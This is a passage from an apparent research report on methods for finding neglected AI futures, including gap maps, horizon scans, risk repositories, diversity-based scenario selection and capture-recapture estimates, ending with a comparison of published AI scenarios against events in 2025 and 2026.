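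LEAP has since used a simpler form of conditional forecast. In a May and June 2026 survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated many of the risks assuming that a particular scenario of AI progress had come true. This helps separate the danger of rapid progress from other dangers, but the organisers again supplied the scenarios.

### Tying scenarios to questions

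Scoblic and Tetlock's 2020 essay *A Better Crystal Ball* proposes a way to combine scenario planning and forecasting. Planners first write several different scenarios. They then look for earlier developments that would suggest the world was heading towards one of them, and turn these into clusters of questions that forecasters can answer within months or a few years. The answers show which scenario is becoming more likely.

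Suppose a ministry considers a rapid takeoff four times less likely than a plateau. It picks a question that has an 80 per cent chance of a "yes" in the takeoff and a 20 per cent chance in the plateau, such as whether AI will complete a certain week-long research task by 2028. A "yes" would multiply the odds of a takeoff relative to a plateau by four, making the two scenarios equally likely. Even before 2028, a rising forecast would be some evidence for the takeoff.

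This method keeps unlikely scenarios in view and gives planners a reason to return to them. It cannot by itself add a scenario to the set, and a ministry that calculates the odds between two scenarios may forget that a third is possible. To check for missing scenarios, planners could include some questions whose answers should be the same in every scenario in the set. A surprising answer would suggest that the set is incomplete.

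### Calibration as a defence against good stories

Defenders of forecasting can reply that the scenarios a search turns up need to be checked. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Nobody holds writers of vivid scenarios to that standard, so nothing corrects the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed scenario more likely than a less detailed version of it.

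Tetlock describes experimental evidence of this danger in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After working through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, experts gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent. The more open-minded experts, who were usually better forecasters, were more prone to this error. A workshop that produces forty striking AI futures could likewise lead a minister to overestimate their probabilities and spread money too thinly to prepare properly for any of them.

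This is a strong argument for having forecasters assess scenarios that others have written, but a weaker one for letting them decide which to drop. Calibration can be checked only on questions with known answers. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risks by 2100, so it didn't show whose long-range estimates to trust.

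More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

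## Can gaps in the literature point to missing futures?

Forecasters can judge a future only after someone has described it. To make a gap map, researchers count how many existing documents cover each combination of subjects, arrange the counts in a grid, and look at the combinations that few or no documents cover.

Morphological analysis also lists combinations, but a gap map adds evidence about which ones people have already examined. It therefore measures neglect directly, at least by the people who wrote the documents. It is less useful for describing the neglected futures, because an empty cell in a table of publications contains no details of the scenario.

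### How to make a gap map

The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers define the body of texts by type, date, language and place of publication.
2. They choose the rows and columns of the grid, such as topics down the side and outcomes across the top.
3. They read each document and assign it to one or more cells.
4. They enter the number of documents in every cell.
5. They look for an explanation of each empty or nearly empty cell.

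The third step needs a check that different readers would make the same decisions. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed how computer scientists use scenarios. Two of them screened abstracts in rounds of 50 until their decisions agreed almost perfectly (0.94 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them then screened the remaining 355 abstracts alone.

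The choice of rows and columns determines which gaps can appear. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) surveys more than 8,500 publications on AI in sustainability research under eight headings, including oceans, fresh water and cities. The editors chose the headings in advance and acknowledge that they could have framed them differently or added others. A subject that fits none of the eight is left off the map entirely, so it doesn't show up as an empty cell.

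### Why a cell may be empty

An empty cell may mean that a scenario has been neglected. But the combination may also be impossible or too unimportant to write about, or existing documents may describe it under another name.

It makes sense to check the vocabulary first, because that takes only another search. Barnett and colleagues found computer scientists using six main names for much the same method. "Speculative design" was the main term in 33 of the 59 papers they reviewed, and "scenario building" in only two. Their search terms did not include "scenario planning" or "design fiction", so they may have missed some papers. Researchers can test a search by collecting relevant documents another way, such as from colleagues, and checking whether the search finds them.

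To test whether a combination is impossible, a researcher has to ask what would need to be true for it to happen. Records of real events help, since anything that has happened is possible. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a tool for exploring risks from academic writing, real incidents and governance documents. Researchers can use such data to check whether a danger that few documents mention has already hurt somebody. Finding no incidents is much weaker evidence that the danger is impossible, especially for a new technology.

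The importance of a gap has to be judged from outside the literature. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* identified questions that people rated as highly relevant but that few review articles had covered in ten years. Many concerned freshwater ecosystems, the influence of social structures on how people treat the environment, or the effects of conservation work. A count of publications alone would not have distinguished these questions from ones that few people thought worth reviewing. However, the raters may have the same blind spots as the researchers who write the literature.

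### Turning an empty cell into a scenario

Suppose researchers collect 120 documents about harm from AI and sort them by the main harm each describes and how quickly it arrives. The number is invented.

| Main harm | Days | Months | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| Lost income | 4 | 14 | 22 | 40 |
| Loss of political freedom | 6 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of human skills | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
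| Mistreatment of AI systems | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 32 | 48 | 120 |

Some cells would be empty by chance. If the type of harm had no connection with its speed, the expected count in a cell would be:

Expected count = row total × column total ÷ number of documents

For the loss of human skills within days, this gives an expected count of 16 × 40 ÷ 120, or about 5. The chance that none of the 16 documents would fall in the "Days" column is about 0.15 per cent, so the empty cell needs an explanation. For the mistreatment of AI systems within days, the expected count is only 1, and the cell would be empty about 30 per cent of the time. That row stands out because it contains only three documents in total.

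The largest shortfall is in the cell for deaths or injuries that build up over years, which contains only two documents against an expected 16. Slightly worse medical advice given to millions of patients could cause such harm. Anyone who looked only for empty cells would miss this gap.

An organisation could lose a skill within days, even though people don't forget their jobs that quickly. Its staff could lose the skill over several years without anyone noticing, while an AI service did the work, and the service could then stop. Before calling this future neglected, the researchers should look at writing on pilots who depend on autopilots and on how companies cope with computer failures. If those fields already describe something similar, only the AI literature has neglected it. The researchers could also ask hospital managers how serious such a loss would be.

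The resulting scenario might begin in 2027, when a national hospital network starts letting AI read nearly all its scans and stops training most new radiologists. In 2033 a court orders the only supplier to withdraw its model because of a safety defect. The network has 40 people left who can read scans unaided, and the work once took 900. After eleven weeks of delayed cancer diagnoses, the government asks the court to allow the defective model back into use.

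The grid supplied only the pairing of lost skills with a sudden onset. The analyst had to think of the withdrawn service to explain how the two could occur together. This added a parameter that was not in the table, whether an AI service can suddenly become unavailable. A gap map can therefore lead to a missing parameter, but only if an empty cell prompts somebody to think of it.

### Gap maps and discoveries in other fields

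Development researchers have been making evidence gap maps since about 2010. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funds and reviews studies of aid programmes, did much to establish the method. Its maps list types of programme down the side, such as cash payments to poor families, and outcomes across the top, such as school attendance. The maps show which cells have no studies and which have many studies but no good review of them. The literature on AI futures could have both kinds of gap. A future might appear in no document, or in a passing sentence in fifty documents without anyone developing it into a scenario.

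Funders can use these maps to decide which studies to pay for. That is a practical success, but it is weak evidence that the method finds important omissions, because a newly filled cell shows only that somebody commissioned a study.

Literature-based discovery has produced a more striking result. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical articles that hardly cited each other. One set reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, made platelets less likely to clump, and affected how blood vessels constrict. The other described problems with the same three things in patients with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and painful in the cold. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help these patients, an idea no published article had suggested.

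Three years later, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a small controlled trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for people with the primary form of the disease, but not for those whose symptoms came with another illness. Still, Swanson's method had produced a specific prediction that he published before anyone tested it, which most of the methods described so far have not done.

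In the general pattern, one literature connects A with B, another connects B with C, and nobody has connected A with C. An analyst could look for this pattern in research on AI. Suppose legal researchers report that AI makes lawsuits very cheap to write, and specialists in court management report that a sudden rise in lawsuits delays every case. Together, these findings suggest a future in which ordinary people can easily start a case but can't get a timely verdict.

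Swanson's success is not evidence of how many suggestions of this kind would fail. If A is connected with 50 intermediate subjects, and each of these with 100 others, there are up to 5,000 candidates to check. Developers of later software have often tested whether it could rediscover Swanson's own findings, including a 1988 link between magnesium and migraine. Passing this test shows that the software can find a known answer somewhere in its list, but people using it on a new subject would still have to recognise the right candidate.

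### The conservation scans

Conservation researchers have the best long-term record. Every year since 2009 a panel has published 15 emerging issues that could affect wildlife and ecosystems but that few conservationists know about. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* gives biofuels as an example of the surprises the scans should prevent. Europe and North America introduced biofuels before conservationists were ready for the consequences.

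In a horizon scan, a panel nominates issues, so it can raise a subject that no existing table contains. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026) describes how 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers scored 96 issues, discussed the top 35 at a workshop and chose 15. One was the effect of appetite-suppressing drugs on how people use land, which connects two subjects that few people would look up together.

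After ten years, the organisers checked the first list. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) used scientific articles and news reports to judge how each of its 15 issues had developed. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Over the same period, 12 conservation organisations became more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them.

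Eleven out of 15 is a good result for a list of subjects chosen partly because they were obscure. Publishing the list also kept the organisers from remembering only their successes. But they assessed their own work and reviewed only the issues that made the final list. The 2026 panel dropped 81 of its 96 candidates. If most of the issues the first panel dropped also grew in importance, its members were good at nominating issues but added little by choosing among them. Articles and news reports also measure attention, which the scan itself may have increased. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) reports that the scan's organisers now value it more for preparedness than for prediction.

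### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built the MIT AI Risk Repository from documents that divide AI risks into categories, and they have added to it since. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

The original search produced 17,288 records. The researchers screened 7,945 of them with software that learned from their decisions which records were likely to be relevant, and stopped when more screening seemed unlikely to help. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Only 21 of those came from the database search, while 13 came from following references and citations and nine from experts. A gap that appeared in a keyword search alone could therefore easily have been a failure of the search.

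Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and loss of human autonomy. The average document covered eight of these, and the broadest covered 20. More than three-quarters of the documents discussed failures of AI systems, but only 7 per cent mentioned risks from many AI systems interacting, such as collusion or a chain of failures. Only two documents, or 3 per cent, discussed the welfare and rights of AI systems.

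The count of two documents shows that people who draw up general lists of AI risks usually leave out AI welfare. It does not measure how much is written about the subject overall, because the researchers excluded documents that dealt with a single category of risk. An entire book on AI welfare would not have counted. The omission matters because companies and regulators may use such lists as checklists.

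The repository also can't contain an empty row. Its creators adjusted their categories to fit the risks they had collected, so each subdomain reflects something somebody had written. The first version had 23 subdomains, but none for interacting AI systems. Until they added one, no count could have shown how few documents covered that subject.

A subdomain gives much less information than a scenario, since the repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is or how risks affect one another. Looking for gaps among pairs of subdomains would be closer to a search for futures. There are 276 pairs, and few documents can cover any of the 23 that include AI welfare. One of those, AI welfare and competition between developers, suggests a future in which one country restricts how companies may treat AI systems and loses much of its AI industry to a country that doesn't.

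The project has also begun to include evidence from outside academic lists. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes nine added documents, including a classification drawn from 499 publicly reported AI incidents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to categories that include AI risks. Comparing this map with the repository could show which risks researchers often discuss but lawmakers leave out.

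### What companies publish about AI in use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in research from five AI companies and six American universities. Their sample was 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and a language model classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They also searched the titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where AI in everyday use could do serious harm. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received a share of the credit.

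| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share about safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55 |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94 |

Together, these areas made up 6 per cent of university papers and 4 per cent of company papers. The universities published about 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies concentrate on testing and adjusting models before release and neglect what happens afterwards.

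The percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, so they don't show how companies divide their safety research. The finance row includes every paper that mentions finance, and only 18 per cent of those were about safety, so in that respect the table understates the gap.

The choice of keywords could also make a gap look larger. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to AI or relationships with it. Their search terms for that topic included "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy", but nothing about emotions, loneliness or dependence. In March 2025, the last month of the sample, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research on people's emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which those terms could easily have missed. One project wouldn't fill the gap, but it shows how much a count of zero can depend on the search terms.

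Slattery and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the risks listed in the MIT repository arise after a model's release and only 13 per cent before it. This suggests that people expect most of the harm after release, while companies seem to publish mostly on the period before it. A neglected scenario might therefore begin with a model that passes every test and then causes harm over years of ordinary use.

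### Reviews of scenario writing

Barnett and colleagues began with 555 records from the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library, published between January 2015 and January 2025. Of the 59 papers they kept, 21 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those were from 2022 or later. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what users and other affected people wanted. Only ten papers aimed mainly to anticipate threats.

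Those ten papers tended to cover whichever technology was prominent at the time. One paper from 2019 covered connected devices in the home, and one from 2020 covered privacy. Three papers in 2022 and 2023 covered virtual and augmented reality, and four in 2024 covered AI. Ten papers are too few to establish a pattern, but researchers who write about threats only once a technology is prominent will not give much early warning.

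The review contains a gap that it does not discuss. Twelve of the papers it covers helped marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures, but only one of these was mainly about AI. Given the share of AI papers in the whole review, one would expect about four. The way the papers were sorted may explain part of the shortfall, since a project on chatbots for migrant workers counted as research on users' needs. But the shortfall is at least a reason to ask which AI futures these groups would describe.

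Writing about artificial general intelligence is harder to map. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed it for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and state that their review is not systematic. Most of the influential work appears on blogs, forums and forecasting sites rather than in indexed journals, so they relied on their knowledge of the field. Language models wrote most of the draft, which the researchers checked and corrected. This is a risky way to look for omissions because such models tend towards common ideas. The researchers say they watched for blind spots that the models might share.

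They name five gaps:

- Few outsiders have tested the most influential forecasting models.
- Forecasters need more questions that resolve within six to 24 months, to show whose judgement to trust.
- Tests of AI ability wear out faster than researchers replace them.
- No well-tested model connects technical ability with changes in the economy.
- There are no real-time indicators that would warn of a rapid gain in ability.

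Most of these gaps are in methods rather than in the futures people have considered. The gap about the economy comes closest to a missing future, and it concerns the main source of disagreement in the economic forecasts that Karger and colleagues studied.

Sarma and colleagues themselves leave out a scenario of long stagnation. They accept that a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash could cause one, but they assume that investment and progress will continue at some rate. Others have developed this scenario, including the OECD in its stalled trajectory and the Centre for Future Generations in "The Plateau". A scenario's absence from one review is therefore poor evidence that the literature has neglected it.

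### Scenarios drawn from a database

In *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Costa and Aparicio (2025) used a literature search to produce scenarios directly. They searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for articles that mentioned AI along with a word such as "ethics", "policy" or "economy" and another such as "trends" or "forecasts". A program grouped words that tended to occur together into six topics. The researchers rated each topic for impact and uncertainty and kept those that were high on both.

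Such a search can stray far from its subject. One topic consisted of words like "gene", "protein" and "breast", and the program labelled it "Unclassified". Another was about solar and wind power, and none of its ten leading words referred to AI. No topic covered war, employment or control over AI systems.

All six topics received a high impact rating, so the selection depended only on the uncertainty ratings. Education, renewable energy and financial markets remained. Costa and Aparicio combined these three into four scenarios: an optimistic future, technological stagnation, a focus on sustainability, and an economic downturn. All three areas do well in the optimistic future and badly in the downturn.

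This method finds what many people have already written about, which is the opposite of looking for gaps. The researchers also modelled economic growth, well-being and technology with equations in which each rises along a curve towards a ceiling. If the growth rate is positive, only random noise can make any of the three fall in these equations, even in a downturn. To find neglected futures with the same data, they could have looked for pairs of topics that rarely appear in the same article, as Swanson did.

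### What the counts leave out

Researchers who take their rows from the literature will have no row for a feature of the future that nobody has written about. Nominations from a panel can help, as in the conservation scans, but the discovery then comes from the panel rather than the count.

The maps also cover only part of what people have written. Slattery et al. and Barnett et al. included only English documents, so a future that looks neglected may be a routine subject in Chinese policy journals. Searches of academic databases also tend to miss websites and blogs, where much of the most widely read writing on AI futures appears, including *AI 2027*. Barnett et al. dropped 167 records in the first screening because they were not full research articles. Many were short early papers that were otherwise relevant, and unusual ideas may well appear first in that form.

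Research inside companies is even harder to count. Developers keep records of how people use their models and what goes wrong, but outsiders rarely see them. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. A gap in its published work could therefore mean that its staff have ignored a danger, or that they have studied it closely and not published the results.

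Publication also takes time. Barnett and colleagues had to add papers from a 2024 conference by hand because the digital library had not yet listed them. Sarma and colleagues note that, while they were writing, four leading developers released major models within 25 days. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 needed two updates by the end of the year because AI was advancing too fast for an annual schedule.

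## How are a few scenarios chosen from thousands, and when can the search stop?

A systematic search can produce far more scenarios than anyone will read, so someone has to cut the list and may discard a neglected future that the search found.

This can happen even when the list is very short. Abdelwahed and colleagues base a small oil-crisis model on a Shell exercise from 1972. Its two yes/no parameters are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether the region stays at peace, which gives four outcomes. They develop two, war with a united cartel and peace with a divided one, and leave out the others because an analyst would find them less insightful. Yet Shell's own "surprise-free" scenario assumed one of the omitted outcomes, peace with a united cartel.

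*Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018) gives three reasons for keeping only a few scenarios. Readers can pay close attention to only a few, testing a policy against each one takes computing time, and developing them in detail costs money. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* contains 40 scenarios but uses six as illustrations, one for each scenario group.

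### Five rules and five different answers

Suppose the ministry with the retraining plan has listed five futures and can keep only two. As before, the plan fails if more than 100,000 people are waiting for a course. A lower inconsistency score is better. All the figures are invented.

| Future | Inconsistency | Probability (%) | People waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Slow adoption of AI, steady budget | 0 | 45 | 20,000 |
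| B. Slow adoption, budget cut | 1 | 25 | 90,000 |
| C. Fast adoption, budget increase | 0 | 15 | 60,000 |
| D. Fast adoption, budget cut | 3 | 5 | 300,000 |
| E. Fast adoption, steady budget | 1 | 10 | 180,000 |

Each of the usual rules picks a different pair:

- **Highest consistency:** A and C.
- **Highest probability:** A and B.
- **Greatest relevance to a decision:** C and E, if the ministry is deciding whether to raise the training budget. Adoption is fast in both, and the budget determines whether the plan works.
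- **Greatest difference:** B and C, which are at opposite ends of both parameters.
- **Greatest damage to the current plan:** D and E.

Only the last rule keeps D, the worst future on the list. Choosing by probability repeats any mistake in the forecasts, so it will drop an outcome whose probability they underestimate. Choosing by consistency removes D because fast adoption would normally raise tax revenue and make a cut less likely. Relevance depends on which decisions the ministry is already considering.

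Eker and Kwakkel point out that choosing scenarios by damage covers only severe cases. They also note that different policies fail in different futures, so a set chosen to test one plan may be a poor test of its rivals. Scenario discovery describes dangerous conditions as ranges, so someone still has to pick a point within each range.

The ministry's most different pair contains no future in which the plan fails, because the ministry compared causes instead of results. If it had compared the number of people waiting, it would have chosen A and D. Eker and Kwakkel select scenarios by how much their results differ.

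### How diversity selection works

*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) argues that sets of scenarios often either stay close to business as usual or mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. To avoid both faults, it proposes calculating which set is the most diverse.

The calculation needs a distance between scenarios. For yes/no parameters, this can be the number of parameters on which two scenarios differ. Analysts can give some parameters more weight, or count the steps between values such as low, medium and high. In the basic version, they choose the set of scenarios whose closest pair is as far apart as possible.

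For example, a scenario could have four parameters: the pace of AI progress (fast or slow), the number of leading developers (few or many), the rules (strict or light) and job losses (high or low). If 0 stands for the first value of each parameter and 1 for the second, 0000 means fast progress, few developers, strict rules and high job losses.

With four parameters that each take two values, every pair among the scenarios 0000, 1100 and 0011 differs in at least two parameters. No set of three scenarios can have every pair differ in at least three. On each parameter, at least two of the three scenarios must share a value, so the parameter can separate at most two of the three pairs. Four parameters therefore provide at most eight differences, but three pairs with three differences each would need nine.

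A set's closest pair is not a complete measure of its diversity, as three possible sets show.

| Set | Distances between pairs | Smallest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000, 1100, 0011 | 2, 2, 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 0000, 1100, 1010 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 0000, 0001, 1111 | 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 2.67 |

The middle set ties with the top one on smallest distance, but job losses are high in all three of its scenarios. The bottom set ties with the top one on mean distance, but two of its scenarios are nearly the same. Carlsen and colleagues therefore use a weighted sum, which Eker and Kwakkel write as:

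Diversity = (1 − w) × smallest distance + w × mean distance

Setting the weight w to 0 gives the basic version. Any weight between 0 and 1 puts the top set ahead of the other two, but leaves it tied with many others. Of the 560 possible sets of three, 208 have a smallest distance of 2, and 144 of those also have the highest possible mean, so someone has to choose among the 144 on other grounds.

Larger problems need a shortcut. Choosing five scenarios from the 210 combinations left in the Centre for Future Generations' table would mean comparing about 3.2 billion sets. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) uses a common shortcut to narrow down a large number of computer experiments. It starts with one candidate, then repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen.

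The same shortcut can determine how many scenarios to keep. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses it to pick test cases for AI models and stops when the next pick would be too similar to an earlier one. In the example with four parameters, at most eight scenarios can all differ from one another in at least two parameters, so a ninth would differ from one of them in only one parameter.

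### What diversity selection has shown

Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues applied their diversity measure to the storylines behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios and found that the set was not maximally diverse. A set can be less than maximally diverse for good reasons, such as leaving out futures that nobody needs to plan for. The cross-impact audit of the same scenarios was more informative because it found a particular kind of future that they underrepresented.

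Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, measured the diversity of six major sets and found them relatively diverse. They also describe a trade-off in which adding scenarios covers more of the space but makes the set more repetitive.

Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) were the first to combine diversity with damage to a policy when choosing scenarios, in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*. They applied the method to plans for climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins. They added the criteria one at a time to show how each changed the selection, and concluded that the combination made the choice systematic and transparent. This makes the selection easier to check, but it doesn't show that the chosen scenarios led to better infrastructure.

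Eker and Kwakkel tested how the choice of scenarios affects plans, using a standard exercise in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year. They kept only the scenarios in which every result was in the worse half of its range, then chose the most diverse set from those. A computer searched for good pollution policies in each chosen scenario. The resulting policies held up better across many futures and offered a wider variety of trade-offs than policies designed for a single reference scenario.

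The comparison shows the value of planning for several bad futures instead of one expected future. Eker and Kwakkel did not test whether diversity selection is better than choosing by damage alone, because they saw no fair way to pick scenarios for that comparison. Their filter could also exclude an important future. It would reject a scenario with a ruined lake and a thriving economy, because one of the results is good.

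### The case against diversity

A rule that chooses scenarios for their distance from one another tends to pick unlikely extremes. Suppose each of four independent parameters has an 80 per cent chance of taking its usual value. There is a 41 per cent chance that all four do, and a 0.16 per cent chance that none does. The rule would readily choose both of these scenarios, because no two are farther apart.

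There is also some evidence that unusual ideas tend to be worse. *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (Kornish and Ulrich, 2011) analysed 1,368 ideas for products and businesses from five groups of students. Ideas that resembled many others tended to get higher ratings. But the ratings came from other students in the same courses, who judged whether an idea was appealing or likely to succeed. Many people may think of the same product because many people want it, which isn't a reason to prepare for a familiar future.

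Supporters of diversity can reply that the rule should apply only to scenarios that have already passed other tests. Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues apply it to feasible scenarios, and a ministry could also set a minimum probability. An unlikely scenario fills only one of the five places in the final set, which is a smaller loss than filling all five with versions of business as usual.

Another reply is to change what the rule rewards. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for self-driving cars, aims to choose scenarios so that every scenario left out is close to a chosen one. If two points must be chosen on a scale from 0 to 100, the pair farthest apart is 0 and 100, which leaves 50 far from both. The pair that best covers the scale is 25 and 75, which puts every point within 25 of one of them. Choosing for coverage would avoid most of the odd scenarios at the edges, but *ScenicRules* uses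 the shortcut described above, which picks the farthest candidate each time and so still tends to choose them.

### Estimating how many scenarios remain

A search may stop producing new scenarios because it has found them all or because the people searching have run out of ideas. Researchers who screen thousands of papers for a review have a similar problem. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* points out that reviewers don't know what share of the relevant papers they have found until they have read every record. It therefore recommends that reviewers who stop early report how confident they are that they have found a given share.

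Capture-recapture is a way to estimate that share. Biologists catch some animals in an area, mark them, release them and later catch a second sample. If half the marked animals turn up again, the second sample probably contains about half of all the animals. With n₁ animals in the first sample, n₂ in the second and m in both, the formula is:

Estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one team lists 20 AI scenarios, a second team lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so its 15 are probably about half of all the scenarios. The estimated total is therefore 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams found 25 different scenarios, so an estimated 5 remain unseen. This example is only an illustration, because the published uses of the method counted things other than AI scenarios.

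Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the work of Eick and colleagues to estimate how many defects remain after two or more inspectors have checked a program. Medical researchers have used it to estimate how many papers a review missed. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two reviews for which the estimate depended heavily on the statistical model. For a review about blocked tubes in the bile duct, the estimate was 82 missing papers under one model and 127 under another. For a review about excess iron in patients with sickle cell disease, the estimates were 140 and 188.

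Kornish and Ulrich came closest to counting scenarios. They used a related formula, in which N is the number of ideas collected, u is the number of different ideas among them, and T is the estimated total:

u = T × (1 − e^(−N/T))

The students submitted 311 ideas for new classroom technologies, of which 271 were different. The formula gives an estimate of about 1,100 different ideas that people like them could produce, so they had found roughly a quarter. But two ideas counted as the same only if at least 70 per cent of the raters who saw both agreed that they were. When half the raters were enough, there were 216 different ideas, and the formula gives a total of only about 400.

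Matching scenarios across teams would be at least as hard. If a judge recognised only 6 of the teams' 10 shared scenarios, the estimated total would rise from 30 to 50, and the estimated number unseen from 5 to 21.

### Why shared assumptions make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that the two samples are independent and that every item is equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 60 scenarios, but both teams assume that a private company will build the leading AI systems, which rules out 30 of the scenarios. Their lists could still contain 20 and 15 scenarios with 10 in common. The formula would then estimate 30 scenarios in total, and since the teams have found 25, it would imply that 5 remain unseen when the true number is 35.

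Less extreme differences have the same effect. If some scenarios come easily to everyone, they appear on both lists, and the large overlap makes the search look nearly complete. When Kornish and Ulrich allowed some ideas to be more common than others, all five of their estimates rose by 4 to 10 per cent. This correction can't account for ideas that nobody in the group could have had. Kornish and Ulrich note that schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would produce different ideas for surgical instruments.

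Teams that deliberately search in different places cause the opposite error, an overestimate. A team of engineers and a team of lawyers may find only 5 scenarios in common, which doubles the estimate to 60 even if the true total is 40. Such teams may therefore search better but give a less reliable estimate.

*Reducing unknown risk*, a review of industrial safety, reports a significant gap between the accident scenarios that companies foresee and those seen in major accidents. Two safety teams at the same company could easily agree with each other and still miss the same scenarios.

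### When another scenario is unlikely to be new

If a language model is producing the scenarios, the number of kinds of scenario that have appeared only once is a simpler signal. *STADS* (2018) applies a method from ecology to automated software testing. The method estimates the chance that the next test will reveal something new by dividing the number of things seen exactly once by the number of tests so far. If 400 drafts include 20 kinds of scenario that have each appeared once, the next draft has about a 5 per cent chance of being a new kind, so the expected wait for one is about 20 drafts. If only two kinds have appeared once, the expected wait is about 200 drafts.

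This estimate tends to be cautious. In simulations with 20 equally common software bugs, *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) found that the estimate was never lower, on average, than the true chance of meeting an undiscovered bug. But it measures how often unseen scenarios would appear, not how many there are or how much they matter. A thousand unseen futures, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in a draft, would together account for only a 1 per cent chance.

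The figure also applies only to one model with one set of instructions. When it gets low, the user should change the model, instructions or parameters before deciding to stop. If the new source quickly produces scenarios that would change the decision, the low figure showed only that the old source had run out.

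## Which recent AI developments did published scenarios miss, and why?

Once a team stops searching for scenarios, it can learn what it missed only as events unfold. Several groups published AI scenarios early enough that four of their documents can be compared with the events of 2025 and 2026.

### Four documents and their cutoffs

The UK's GO-Science wrote the oldest set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), for a summit in November 2023. The text is dated January 2024 but became public in April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. The Centre for Future Generations stopped adding developments that month and published in July. The OECD paper is dated 3 February 2026.

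In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that cost a fraction of what its Western competitors spent on training. Only the British set could have failed to anticipate this release, because the other three documents had cutoffs after it.

The documents also had different purposes. GO-Science wanted difficult worlds in which to test policies, so it left out action by the British government and largely benign futures. The Centre for Future Generations says it chose the scenarios in *The future of AI* partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking.

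*AI 2027* tells one story with two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next, and they scrapped the result and began again many times. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the writers, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. Leaving an event out of such a story is therefore not a failed forecast, but it means the story didn't help readers prepare for that event.

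The OECD offers its four scenarios, which run from stalled to accelerated progress, as a baseline for analysing later developments. Progress has to happen at some pace, so the set can hardly be wrong. The faster improvement that METR found since early 2026 fits the accelerated end. But a set that varies only the pace cannot distinguish a world in which a government works closely with its AI companies from an equally fast one in which they fight each other in court. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenario paper also draws on a trial set of indicators of AI capability. Readers who use such indicators to score abilities separately could see if one is ahead of the rest.

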